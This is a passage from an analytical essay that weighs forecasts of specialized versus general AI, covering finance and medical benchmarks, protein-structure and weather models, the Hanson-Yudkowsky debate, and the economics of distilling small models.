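Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg, a financial data company, built BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. They collected 363 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of financial text, including news, company filings and web pages, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Bloomberg's analysts had been collecting and curating financial documents for forty years. Wu and colleagues thought earlier specialist models had shown that "general models cannot replace them", and they reported that BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks by a wide margin.

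Within months, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with much narrower models that other researchers had trained for single tasks. The table shows GPT-4's best score across the prompting methods they tried. Scores are out of 100 and give the percentage of correct answers for the two question-answering tasks. The other tasks use F1 scores, which are lowered both by missing right answers and by giving wrong ones.

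| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinions in financial news and short posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Judging investors' mood in tweets about a stock | not tested | 72 | 72 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
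| Identifying relations in company filings | not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Answering numerical questions about financial reports | not tested | 78 | 69 |
| Answering such questions in a conversation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both have scores. Compared with the narrow models, it was clearly better at answering questions and about as good at judging opinions, but clearly worse at classifying headlines, finding names and identifying relations. Li and colleagues suggest that the training of models like GPT-4 improves their reasoning but wasn't designed for the precise labelling that the last two tasks require.

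The best narrow model for finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method. It scored 83 after training on financial agreements similar to those in the test. The same kind of model trained on general data scored 17, less than half of what GPT-4 scored without any examples. A narrow model can therefore be by far the best choice for one fixed job and still do very badly on a slightly different one. The test had only 98 examples.

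The comparison between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT is also less fair than it looks. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper instead of running the model themselves, and they think GPT-4 may have done better because it is larger. A closer match for BloombergGPT is OPT, an earlier general model with 66 billion weights. BloombergGPT beat OPT on all five shared tasks, including by 75 to 52 on opinions in news and posts and by 43 to 28 on questions in a conversation. It also beat BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion weights, on all five.

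These results suggest that financial data helped when the models were of a similar generation, but that the greater capability of a later general model outweighed that advantage. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Bloomberg's paper appeared. A specialist model has to compete with the general models available when it is finished, which may be much better than the ones its developers had in mind when they started.

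### GPT-4 against a medical model

Google made Med-PaLM 2, a different kind of specialist, by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, PaLM 2, for medical questions. Nori and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could match it without any change to GPT-4's weights. Their main test, MedQA, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 81.4 percent correctly, compared with 86.5 percent for Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues then developed a more elaborate procedure called Medprompt. It works in three steps:

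- For each test question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a set of training questions. It measures similarity with the cosine formula that Drexler proposed for matching requests to services, but uses it to choose examples for one model instead of choosing between models.
- The program puts these five questions in the prompt, together with explanations of the answers that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. It uses only explanations that led GPT-4 to the correct answer.
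- GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, making 27 percent fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It also beat Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the other eight medical tests and tied on the last. Some of the leads were tiny. On a 500-question test about research papers, GPT-4 scored 82.0 percent and Med-PaLM 2 scored 81.8 percent, a difference of one question.

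The experiment also produced a small example of Sutton's lesson. GPT-4 scored 83.8 percent on MedQA when Nori and colleagues gave it sample explanations that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompts, and 86.9 percent when they used explanations GPT-4 had written itself.

Medprompt also worked outside medicine. On exams in fields such as law, accounting, electrical engineering and nursing, it raised GPT-4's average score by 7.3 points over asking the question plainly, about as much as in medicine. Nori and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with specialist models in those fields, but the result suggests that adapting a general model to a new field can cost very little, and the argument from shared costs depends on this.

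The medical comparison was uneven, and not always in GPT-4's favour. Med-PaLM 2's score on each test was the best from several approaches, and its method could take up to 44 runs per question, while GPT-4 used the same five-run procedure throughout. Med-PaLM 2's developers had fine-tuned it on parts of the same tests, but Medprompt also drew on the tests' training questions, so GPT-4 had specialist material in its prompt.

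Another worry is that GPT-4 might have seen the test questions during its original training. Nori and colleagues had found no sign of this in earlier work, but could not rule it out. To check that they had not tailored Medprompt to the questions they worked with, they set aside a fifth of each test until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth than on the rest. They also warn that success on multiple-choice exams doesn't show that a model would be useful in real medical practice. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and one member worked at OpenAI.

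The biggest problem with using this result against specialists is that the two systems came from different base models. If GPT-4 was already the stronger model, its win is weak evidence about whether medical fine-tuning is worthwhile. With simple prompts, Med-PaLM 2 had been ahead on seven of the nine tests, so the fine-tuning may well have helped. A fairer test would compare a general model with a version of the same model fine-tuned for medicine, giving both equally good prompts. Nori and colleagues recommend further work on fine-tuning, which they think might add to the gains from better prompts.

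## Which of the early forecasts came true

The results in finance and medicine count against the forecast of many narrow AI services, but some of the claims in that forecast held up much better than others.

The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate by whether events would have surprised someone who believed a claim more than someone who rejected it. A claim counts as right if its believers had less cause for surprise and wrong if they had more. It counts as undecided if the evidence is mixed, the predicted event could still happen, or the wording fits any outcome.

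### The claims about specialized services

The claim about small insights in the table is Hanson's. The others come from Drexler's 2019 report.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fields call for "loosely-coupled learning processes" | Developers train one model on text from almost every field and adapt it afterwards | Wrong |
| It "would be surprising" if one network design were best for Go, faces and translation | One design spread to most kinds of task, but nobody has shown that it is the best for each | Undecided |
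| On the scale of all human knowledge, "single-system generalization" is "difficult to imagine" | General-purpose models answer questions in most fields | Wrong |
| Learning and competence are "separable in principle and practice" | Developers usually train a model first and then run it with fixed weights | Right |
| "AI systems deliver value by delivering services" | They do, but so would any useful system | Undecided |
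| Progress takes "thousands of small insights" from a large community | Methods spread quickly between developers | Right |
| "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems" | One model does many tasks alone, and some products combine a model with narrower tools | Undecided |

Drexler's clearest mistake was to underestimate how much a single system could learn. Within about four years of his report, GPT-4 was answering exam questions in medicine, law, accounting and nursing. His related forecast of diminishing returns is harder to judge because he didn't say how fast they would diminish, and more spending on training can still be worthwhile when each extra dollar buys less than the one before.

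Drexler was also wrong about separate training, though less badly than some readers think. The 2023 reassessment that faulted him for neglecting foundation models interprets his report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computation as possible. It adds that he may not have meant this. He did allow for services of different sizes and expected developers to fine-tune existing ones for similar tasks.

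Some separate systems also remained in use. In his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler notes that the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had at most about 2 billion weights, and those for controlling robots had about 0.1 billion. The strongest general models had hundreds of billions or even trillions.

Drexler said that no single network design was likely to be the best for Go, faces and translation, which may still be true. AlphaGo, the program that made computer Go famous, combined two networks with a search through possible moves, whereas GPT-3 is mostly one large transformer. Most developers have since settled on the transformer, a design from 2017, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that a better transformer would now help with language, speech and images alike. This counts against the stronger claim that each task would keep its own design,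 but Drexler didn't make that claim. His forecast was also only about design, and two networks with the same design can have entirely different weights.

Drexler was right that AI systems can separate learning from doing. People learn on the job, and AI systems might have had to as well. Few-shot prompting is only a partial exception, because the model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. This doesn't support the case for specialized systems, however, because developers can freeze the weights of a general model as easily as those of a narrow one.

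### Many contributors, few suppliers

Hanson's forecast that many people would contribute to progress also did well. He argued in the debate that new technologies start out in a wide variety of forms and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, for example. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, which would make it easier for developers to use each other's work. This is roughly what happened with the transformer. The same convergence counts against Drexler's forecast that different kinds of task would need different designs.

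Shared methods do not imply many suppliers of leading models. The 2023 reassessment argues that only a few firms can afford to train these models, and that a firm using a hundredth of the leader's computation would have almost no customers. Drexler made no forecast about ownership, so the number of suppliers doesn't show whether he was right.

The reassessment also holds that general-purpose models are the opposite of what Hanson predicted when he wrote that AI would not be lumpy. Tasks share the cost of the general model, so many of them become affordable at about the same time. If Hanson expected each AI service to cover only a narrow range of tasks, he was wrong about scope. He may still have been right about the pace of progress, because one model can cover many tasks without having learned them all at once. The reassessment itself notes that GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2 and GPT-4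 more general than GPT-3, and it expects the trend to continue smoothly.

### Claims that cannot fail

Two of the undecided claims are undecided because of how Drexler worded them. He defined a service so broadly that a chatbot, a spam filter and a superhuman agent running a company all deliver services. If he had predicted that users would get these services from systems that each do one kind of work, the claim would have been easier to disprove, and it would have been wrong about the most widely used products.

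The claim that broad systems coordinate narrower ones is also too loose to test. Drexler counted the parts of a single translation network as support for it, and by that standard even one model that does everything would confirm it. A testable version would be that most requests to a leading AI product pass through several separately trained systems, none of which could do the whole job. GPT-4 answering a medical question by itself counts against this version.

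Drexler's best recent example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford that he describes in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. In Biomni, a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This resembles his forecast, but only some of the packages contain AI models, and the language model directing them is general-purpose. Ngo suspected in 2019 that a coordinator would have to be general.

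Forecasts of the number of AI systems can also be too vague to score, because people can disagree about whether copies count as separate systems. The 2023 reassessment credits Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge, unified system. A critic accepted the number of running copies but replied that nobody had ever doubted that AI systems could be copied. The critic argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same weights and memories, so there were only a handful of systems in the sense that mattered. In the critic's view, millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would have been much closer to Drexler's forecast, but there was no sign of them.

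### How Drexler judges his own forecast

In his 2023 retrospective, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but that one general technology could translate, summarize, hold conversations, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated than a collection of services. But he thought his abstract model of how people develop and organize AI still fitted the facts quite well.

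He later concluded from the ease of adapting language models that "generality facilitates specialization." In 2019, he had expected general capability to come from combining narrow services. He now expected the general model to come first and developers to derive specialists from it, which could produce many sets of weights but only a few lineages. The 2023 reassessment similarly predicts that developers will make specialized versions, mainly because they cost less to run.

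Drexler is more confident in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. He admits that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but holds that "the broader picture remains intact". He predicts that large models will increasingly direct smaller specialists, so being a generalist will become one specialty among others.

His new argument is about the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. If developers increase both by the same factor, a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much to train. The table shows what the training budget for one model with 500 billion weights could buy instead.

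| Weights per model | Number of models | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion |

By this count, the smaller models could together hold 10 or 100 times as much information as the large model. But the count overstates the advantage if all 10,000 models have to learn the same basics. Each would also see only a hundredth as much text as the large model. Fine-tuning avoids some of the duplicated learning, as Drexler notes, but someone must first train a suitable base model.

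Drexler also has to explain why developers kept building larger general models when specialist models looked so cheap. His answer is that the people who know enough to build a good cardiology model work in hospitals and universities, and few of them can train neural networks. AI companies found it easier to spend money on one big training run than to organize that expertise. He thinks this obstacle is now disappearing because AI systems can help cardiologists prepare data and test a model. If he is right, work should start to shift back from general models to specialist ones. This is a better forecast than his original claim about coordination because it can be proved wrong.

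Drexler's evidence that the change was already under way in 2025 is weak. He says big technology companies were deploying systems in which one model directs others, and he cites figures for the savings. But he says in a footnote that the details come from an AI-written summary of an AI-written research report, that he had not checked them, and that readers shouldn't cite them as facts.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on two years of essays, Drexler states that systems with several components "have become dominant" and that his framework anticipated this. Yet he also calls the work "not an exercise in prediction" but a way to explore options. Either is reasonable, but a framework that makes no predictions can't be credited with a correct forecast when events seem to agree with it. Some readers find his recent work too vague to test. In *how and why to read drexler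 on ai*, Owen recommends Drexler's writing but admits that it can be frustrating. In the discussion that followed, one reader complained of "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically".

### Hanson's record against Yudkowsky's

The table scores Yudkowsky's opposing forecast, a sudden lead for one AI system, along with some other claims from the debate.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
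|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: there will probably be a "fast, local increase in capability", within weeks or hours | No such jump by October 2026 | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky: better algorithms matter much more than computing power | Both improved, but developers relied on enormous increases in computing power | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: one AI project's improvements will mostly "stay put, not spread" | Developers adopted many of each other's methods | Wrong |
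| Yudkowsky: it will be hard for AI systems to trade what they have learned | This is fairly easy between some related models and much harder between unrelated ones | Undecided |
| Hanson: Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, is a promising basis for AI | Neural networks that learn from data overtook it | Wrong |
| Hanson: future AI will owe its abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" | Developers train the leading models on huge amounts of human writing, using huge amounts of computation | Right |

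*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", though it considers anything from a tie to a clear win for him defensible. The debate runs to about 700 pages, and the essay acknowledges that it may have missed important statements. It was written about 15 years after the debate began in 2008, so it couldn't consider later evidence.

Yudkowsky's worst forecast was about computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but progress did not come from small programs on cheap machines. According to one comparison in the discussion of the essay, better algorithms made training 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Other participants objected that researchers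 had to invent methods that could use so much computation, and that the researchers' time was the real bottleneck.

Readers of the essay disagreed most about whether AI systems can trade what they have learned. Yudkowsky had written that even two AI systems with the same design would form thoughts "effectively written in a different language". The essay counts this point in Hanson's favor because developers can sometimes average the weights of two fine-tuned models and get one that works. Critics replied that averaging works only if the two models share a starting point and the early part of their training, and that companies still train most new language models from scratch. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about models from the same lineage, but there is still no simple way to merge what separately trained models have learned.

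His main forecast, a sudden local lead, has no date, so the absence of such a lead by 2026 doesn't refute it. But several of his reasons for expecting the lead to be local have held up poorly. A small team with one computer would find it harder to get far ahead of the world if improvements spread and large training runs need expensive hardware. A large company that kept its methods secret and already had the hardware would face fewer of these obstacles.

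Hanson was right about shared methods and the importance of computation, but these successes also give little support to the forecast of many specialized systems, because both are compatible with a few general models. One participant in the discussion judged that Hanson had clearly won on the importance of computation and large investments, and that Yudkowsky had just as clearly won on very general designs.

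Yudkowsky later claimed that Hanson had expected developers to train systems for many specific fields, with little carrying over between them, and that GPT-3 proved him wrong. He recalled arguing that people design cars without having a part of the brain for it. The essay reports that a search of the debate did not find this argument.

The essay did find a related claim by Yudkowsky, who granted that a narrow program could beat people at chess but doubted that one could match them at biology research "without a whole mind and architecture standing behind it". In his view, a system that could replace a person in that job could also learn many others. The essay could not score this claim because no AI system at the time could plan far enough ahead to do such a job. A program that predicts one property of a molecule better than any biologist wouldn't refute the claim, since that prediction is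 only a small part of a biologist's work.

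## Scientific models that remain specialized

Some AI systems do one small part of a scientist's job far better than any general-purpose model. The clearest cases are protein-structure prediction and weather forecasting, where the leading systems of 2026 are still specialized.

### From a protein's letters to its shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. There are twenty common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers purify the protein, often crystallize it, and locate its atoms with methods such as X-ray crystallography. This can take months or years.

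AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Ordinary software first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. AlphaFold then looks for patterns in this alignment, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. For example, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together.

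The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. It refines the table over many rounds and compares entries in threes to make the distances consistent. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The last part of the network turns the table into coordinates for the atoms.

According to The Scientist, AlphaFold 2's predictions were almost 90 percent accurate, while earlier systems had reached at most 60 percent. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Calpha* that predictions for single chains are often about as accurate as experiments.

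AlphaFold 3 extended the method to groups of molecules, such as a protein with a drug attached. In May, the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, one of AlphaFold 3's newest rivals, together with a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. ESMFold2 can work from a single sequence without an alignment. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 needs 15.8 seconds on one high-end chip for 1,024 amino acids and is 1.3 times as fast as AlphaFold 3. On antibodies attached to their targets, ESMFold2 succeeded in 50 percent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 47 percent, each plus or minus 2 points.

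### From today's weather to next week's

GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, learned to forecast from decades of past weather, whereas conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere. GraphCast starts from the state of the atmosphere at about a million grid points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, lists six quantities that it forecasts at each of 13 heights, including wind, temperature and humidity. Across the grid, this comes to about 81 million numbers, not counting those for the surface.

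GraphCast transfers these numbers to a mesh of points that covers the globe, with links between both neighbouring and distant points. In each round of computation, every point combines its own numbers with those of the points it is linked to, so the effects of distant weather can spread quickly. GraphCast then transfers the result back to the grid as a forecast for six hours later. That forecast becomes the starting point for the next one, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. GenCast, a later model from the same company, works in 12-hour steps and produces many possible forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is.

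The American weather agency NOAA now runs an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based one. Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, reports that the AI system produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing resources of the physics-based system. These figures exclude the computation used for training. NOAA estimates that its AI models may extend the range of forecasts by up to 18 to 24 hours.

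Weather forecasting still needs physics-based models alongside the AI ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI system, AIFS, but still upgrades its conventional system. Every forecast needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the conventional method combines measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. Most leading AI models were also trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced using a physics-based model.

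ECMWF is testing whether AI can work without this help. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a version of AIFS trained directly on observations. This version reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day, but its grid was coarse and its hurricanes were too weak. ECMWF still expects conventional records to remain the trusted source of training data.

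### How general models do on the same tasks

Researchers often measure the accuracy of a predicted protein structure with the TM-score. They lay the predicted structure over the true one as closely as possible and measure the distance *d*<sub>i</sub> between the two positions of each amino acid. For a protein of *L* amino acids,

TM-score = (1/*L*) × Σ 1 / (1 + (*d*<sub>i</sub> / *d*<sub>0</sub>)²)

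where *d*<sub>0</sub> depends on the protein's length and is about 3.7 ten-billionths of a metre for 100 amino acids. An amino acid in exactly the right place counts fully, one that is off by *d*<sub>0</sub> counts half, and one that is off by three times as much counts a tenth. A perfect prediction scores 1.

Liu and colleagues asked four leading general models to write out the coordinates of one atom per amino acid for 180 proteins, without tools. The proteins came from three test sets and had at most 300 amino acids each. For comparison, the table includes ESMFold, the specialist that preceded ESMFold2, and a random walk, which is a chain of steps in random directions.

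| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Proteins published in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The general models were only slightly better than chance. OpenAI got higher scores in its own tests, where models could write and run code but not use specialist models. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average TM-scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased model, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. General models are improving quickly at this task from a very low starting point.

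A protein's sequence is a string of letters, and general language models can infer a lot from it, so "proteins are not text" is not a good explanation for the gap. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, changed single amino acids that enzymes need to work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 such altered enzymes as active, but it classified all 58 as active when the same kind of change was at a position with no known function.

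Fable 5.2 could even predict something about a protein's shape. Mungall and Joachimiak asked it for pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. For 12 proteins with no close match among older published structures, 37 percent of the pairs it gave were right, compared with 2 percent by chance. They did not run AlphaFold on these proteins.

The greater difficulty seems to be the output. A language model has to write coordinates as text, one fragment of a number at a time, and its original training rewards it for predicting the next fragment. Developers can train a structure predictor directly on the distance between each atom's predicted and true positions. They also have many known structures to train on, and a program can score every prediction exactly. The same is true of weather forecasting, where the output is a field of millions of numbers that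 developers can soon check against the actual weather.

Building physical knowledge into a model's design may matter less than it used to. AlphaFold 2 had its table of pairs, but SimpleFold, a newer specialist, uses a standard transformer. In tests by Liu and colleagues on the full FoldBench set of 334 proteins, SimpleFold scored 0.842 and ESMFold scored 0.869. SimpleFold's use of a standard transformer fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but like the chess program of 1997, it can do only one job, largely because of how it was trained.

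A developer could give a general model the same training. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general model. They trained it on protein tasks and placed it between two specialist networks, one that reads the sequence and one that produces the coordinates. The combination scored 0.808 on FoldBench, while the two specialists scored 0.822 without Qwen, although their training also differed in other ways. Negative transfer also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4 to 70.3 percent, though a larger model might have lost less.

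### Where general models have caught up

General models do much better at designing new proteins than at predicting the shapes of existing ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest models match or beat specialists on most of the protein tasks it tested. The table shows some of the results, as reported by IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* and Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). The docking score is for GPT-6.2 and the others are for unreleased models.

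| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a complete structure (average TM-score) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |
| Building a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Finding how a small molecule fits onto a protein (docking) | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

Some of these comparisons may overstate how well the general models perform. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so outperforming it is weak evidence that a general model would outperform newer specialized ones. HeadTopics notes that OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it trained its models on, which makes it hard to tell whether they are solving problems or recalling answers from their training data.

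OpenAI also had a laboratory test 322 small proteins designed to attach to five targets, and 35 of them did. GPT-6.2 wrote the code that generated the proteins' shapes, but a specialist model proposed the amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and others helped choose which ones to make. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, stressed that specialist systems are still necessary at key stages, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

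General models have made less progress in weather. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), an August survey, finds that no system built on a language model matches GraphCast, GenCast or Microsoft's Aurora at numerical prediction. *AgentCaster* (2025) tested how well language models with access to weather data could map tornado risk. The best model scored below 10 percent, while the official human forecast scored 18.31 percent. *Zephyrus* (2025) gave models such as GPT-5.2 tools for analysing weather data. The models could answer many questions about the data but failed completely at forecasting the global climate over three months. Both tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the August survey is better evidence for 2026.

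### Specialists or instruments

AlphaFold and GraphCast show that specialization has survived in some fields, and Yann LeCun and his co-authors cite AlphaFold in arguing for specialized AI. But one can also see these models as instruments, like a biologist's microscope, rather than as additional scientists. A general model that calls AlphaFold may still be the only system in the laboratory that plans anything.

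Much of the evidence favors the instrument view. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these predictors turns a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output and takes no instructions in ordinary language. Language-model systems already call them as tools and read back the results. *From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes ECMWF's work on helping AI agents find and use its data. NOAA's physics-based forecasting program is as specialized as the AI model that now runs beside it, and nobody has counted it as an agent.

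This doesn't refute Drexler. His services did not have to be agents, and a program that predicts protein structures on request is a good example of such a service. AlphaFold and GraphCast are evidence that advanced AI will need more than one set of weights, but they are much weaker evidence for a world of many AI agents that trade with each other. GraphCast can't refuse a request or set a price, and any power it confers belongs to the people who run it.

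It can still matter who owns a specialized model. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, claimed in February 2026 that its own system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how small molecules attach to proteins. The company uses this system in its own search for drugs. If such systems stay private and keep their lead, the owner of the best general model may have to negotiate with the owners of the best specialized ones. That is a reason to expect several powerful owners, even if the specialized models are only tools that never act on their own. Biohub's decision to release its models openly makes this outcome less likely, because anyone can then use them.

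The microscope comparison also leaves out the information lost between the two systems. A language model may read in the literature that a protein changes shape when a certain drug attaches to it, but it can pass on to a structure predictor only what the predictor accepts as input. Ngo's doubt about dividing up work applies here. At least three projects in November 2026 tried to remove the boundary by building structure prediction into a language model: Liu and colleagues' Calpha, *RumiFold* (2026) and Tetra-1, from the Chinese start-up SimpleX.

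SimpleX claims that Tetra-1 beats AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic Labs' system and Claude Opus 5.5 with scientific tools, according to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026). If independent tests confirm this, protein structure prediction, one of the best examples of a task still done by specialized models, will have become a skill of a broader model. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution because they do not yet show that reasoning in language improves a predicted structure.

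Specialist models are also becoming broader within their own fields. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single proteins, and AlphaFold 3 added other molecules. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap beyond AlphaFold* reports that Isomorphic Labs' system also searches for places where a drug could attach and estimates how strongly it would bind. According to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), ECMWF announced in May 2026 that its weather model AIFS would also forecast ocean waves and snow cover. An experimental version now forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

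Each of these additions draws on much of what the model already had to learn. Waves depend on wind, and how a drug attaches to a protein depends on the protein's shape. The savings from shared training, which favored general language models, therefore also favor one broad model per field over a separate model for every task. They give much less reason to merge a weather model with a protein model, because the two have little data in common. Even a general model that predicted structures as accurately as ESMFold2 would have to use very little compute to replace it, since ESMFold2 needs 16 seconds on a single chip.

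## The cost of running a model, and when a smaller one pays

The 2023 reassessment of Drexler's report noted that low running costs could keep specialist language models in use too, even where a general model is just as accurate.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion about 140 billion. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for a given token add to this total. Long texts add some work because the model also compares each token with earlier ones. Belcak and colleagues estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, which roughly matches the difference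 in size.

### The break-even point

Suppose a company can send a request to a general model at a cost of *c*<sub>large</sub>, or spend *F* on building a small specialist that handles the same request for *c*<sub>small</sub>. After *N* requests, the general model has cost *N* × *c*<sub>large</sub> and the specialist *F* + *N* × *c*<sub>small</sub>. The two are equal when

*N* = *F* / (*c*<sub>large</sub> − *c*<sub>small</sub>) = *F* / *s*

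where *s* is the saving per request. If the specialist costs $50,000 to build and reduces the cost of a request from $0.01 to $0.001, it saves $0.009 each time and pays for itself after about 5.6 million requests. How long that takes depends on how busy the company is.

| Requests per day | Time to recover $50,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 15 years |
| 10,000 | about 18 months |
| 100,000 | about 8 weeks |

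The specialized model is a bad investment at 1,000 requests a day, and even 18 months is long enough for a better general model to overtake it.

The formula assumes that both models do the job equally well. If the specialist makes one extra mistake per thousand requests and each mistake costs the company $5, the saving per request falls by half a cent and the break-even point rises to 12.5 million requests. With two extra mistakes per thousand, the specialist never pays for itself.

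### Making a small model by distillation

The cheapest way to get a good small model is often to let a large one produce its training data. Belcak and colleagues describe how a company could replace a large model with small ones in software it already runs:

1. A program records the requests that the software sends to the large model, along with the answers.
2. Developers remove personal and confidential data. Belcak and colleagues think 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.
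3. Another program groups similar requests to find tasks that keep coming up, such as summarizing one type of document.
4. For each task, developers choose a small model that is already fairly good at that kind of work.
5. They fine-tune it on the examples for that task, in some cases by distillation.
6. They retrain the small models from time to time as requests change.

In the simplest form of distillation, the small model learns from the text of the large model's answers. It can learn more from each example if developers also have the probabilities that the large model gave to the alternatives. Suppose a company wants to sort its emails, and the large model considers one email 70 percent likely to be a complaint, 25 percent a refund request and 5 percent an order. The small model's probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent. A common measure of the mismatch is

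Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the large model's probability for each category and *q* the small model's. Here it comes to about 0.12, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training adjusts the small model's weights to reduce the total mismatch over all examples. The label "complaint" alone would not have taught the small model that this email also looks a lot like a refund request.

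Distillation can be cheap. At $0.01 per request, 100,000 answers from the large model cost $1,000, and Belcak and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on one chip. Most of a $50,000 budget would probably go to people who prepare the data and test the result. Like fine-tuning, distillation usually adds new sets of weights but no new lineage.

### Sending only the hard requests to a large model

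A small model can save money even if it can't handle every request. In a cascade, the small model tries first, a check decides whether its answer is good enough, and the large model takes over if it isn't. If *p* is the share of requests passed on, the average cost is

*c*<sub>small</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>large</sub>

At the same prices as before, and with 30 percent of requests passed on to the large model, the cascade costs $0.004, which is 60 percent less than using the large model for everything. Not counting the cost of the check, the cascade is cheaper as long as the small model can handle more than a tenth of the requests.

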